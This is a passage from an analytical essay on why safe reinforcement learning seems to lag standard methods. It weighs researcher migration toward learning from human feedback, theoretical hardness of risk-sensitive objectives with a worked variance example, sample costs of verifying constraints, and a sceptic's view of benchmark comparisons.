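Safety researchers may have shifted to the problem of finding out what people want. Toner and Acharya found three groups of papers, about 4,000 in total, on systems that learn goals from human feedback or demonstrations. In the more recent conference count, "alignment training" is the second-largest safety area, with 457 papers, behind research on how neural networks work internally.

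Work on learning from people was already appearing at a steady rate in the early 2010s, before deep reinforcement learning took off, though it grew substantially later in the decade. Its most cited papers date from 2000, 2004 and 2009. This timing doesn't fit the explanation that researchers simply left safe exploration to work on learning from people. Toner and Acharya also observe that much of this work was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to their users. The researchers who did it may never have considered working on constraints.

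If researchers had migrated, people who had published on constraints or safe exploration would later publish mainly on human feedback, and fewer newcomers would replace them. Checking this requires the publication records of individual researchers, but the existing counts cover only topics and organisations.

Some of the apparent migration may also be the same research in a new setting. Safe RLHF, for example, applies a Lagrangian method from safe reinforcement learning to language models. If someone counting papers classified it only as alignment training, the count would understate the amount of work in safe reinforcement learning.

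### Whether safety is harder in theory

Even if experiments were free, safe learning might be a harder mathematical problem than standard learning. Gu and colleagues report that two ways of including risk are NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. One maximizes average reward minus a multiple of the reward's variance, which measures how much the reward varies between episodes. The other, percentile optimization, maximizes the reward that the policy reaches with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

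A small example shows why variance causes problems. A robot earns either 0 or 10 points in its first step, with equal probability, and can choose to earn 0 or 10 in its second. Suppose its objective is the average total minus 0.3 times the variance.

| Choice in the second step | Possible totals | Average | Variance | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 10 or 20 | 15 | 25 | 7.5 |
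| Take 10 only after an unlucky start | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The second policy scores higher because it discards 10 points after a lucky start. Standard methods such as DQN assume that the best action depends only on the current state, but here it also depends on what the robot earned earlier. Keeping track of every possible history quickly becomes unmanageable. The example also shows that low variance is a poor definition of safety, because discarding points lowers the variance without making anyone safer.

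The usual limit on average cost is much easier to handle. For any fixed weight λ, reward minus λ times cost is itself a reward, so a standard method can learn from it. Lagrangian methods rely on this and only need to find the right weight in addition. The NP-hardness results therefore don't apply to the main Safety Gym problem and can't explain the poor scores there.

A strict limit can still require much more data. Suppose a robot may break a vase in no more than 5% of episodes, and its true rate is 4%. It takes about 1,000 episodes to have an even chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the robot meets the limit. If the true rate is 4.9%, it takes about 126,000. The number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the gap between the true rate and the limit. Comparing rewards requires less precision, because confusing two policies with nearly equal rewards loses almost no reward.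 If the designer tolerates a breakage rate of up to 6%, about 1,000 episodes are also enough when the true rate is 4.9%.

This difficulty would persist in a perfect simulator, but a fast simulator makes it practical to run 126,000 episodes. The difficulty is much more serious on a real machine, where the theoretical problem and the cost of experiments make each other worse. The "Heaven or Hell" problem is more severe, because an agent without outside knowledge cannot guarantee that its first irreversible action is safe, however much money is spent.

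If theory were the main cause, the lag should be worst for the strictest requirements and mild for average limits. Safety during training is the least developed part of the field, but safe methods also do badly with average limits. In CRAX, changing one setting more than doubled the reward of three of them on one task, an improvement that no theorem ruled out. Theory may also have been studied too little to judge, since Gu and colleagues wrote in their review that few studies had examined how much data safe methods need.

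### The case that there is no special lag

A sceptic could say that there is no lag to explain. On this view, all reinforcement learning struggles outside simulators, and safe methods only seem to lag because people compare them with standard methods in simulators, where standard methods do well. Gu and colleagues' remark that most applications are simulations, far from real-world use, applies to the whole field. Most of the obstacles in Dulac-Arnold and colleagues' list are not directly about safety, and the factory heating policy that failed to transfer had been trained with ordinary PPO.

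The sceptic can also question the benchmark comparison, because a constraint rules out some ways of earning reward. Even a perfect safe policy may score less than one that ignores the constraint. In the room with the vase, the straight route earns 14 points and the careful route 10, so a safe robot can reach at most 71% of the careless robot's score. In Safety-Gymnasium's results, CPO earns 30% of PPO's return on the easier task, and nobody knows how much of the missing 70% a better safe method could recover.

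The objection is fair, and benchmark designers could answer it by estimating the best safe score for each task, for example with a planning program that is given the whole map. Even without that estimate, the best safe score on the harder task is very unlikely to be close to zero, because the robot can walk and the obstacles don't fill the floor. Safe methods therefore very probably lag behind what is possible, as well as behind PPO, at least in that simulator.

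The case against a lag is stronger outside simulators. The systems with the best results on real equipment, such as the cooling controllers and the tokamak policy, worked because engineers added limits, checks and a fallback to the learned policy. Standard methods without those protections have no comparable record on that equipment, so they have no lead over safe methods there. A fair test would run a constrained method and a standard one on the same machine, with the same protections and the same amount of tuning, and compare both reward and violations.
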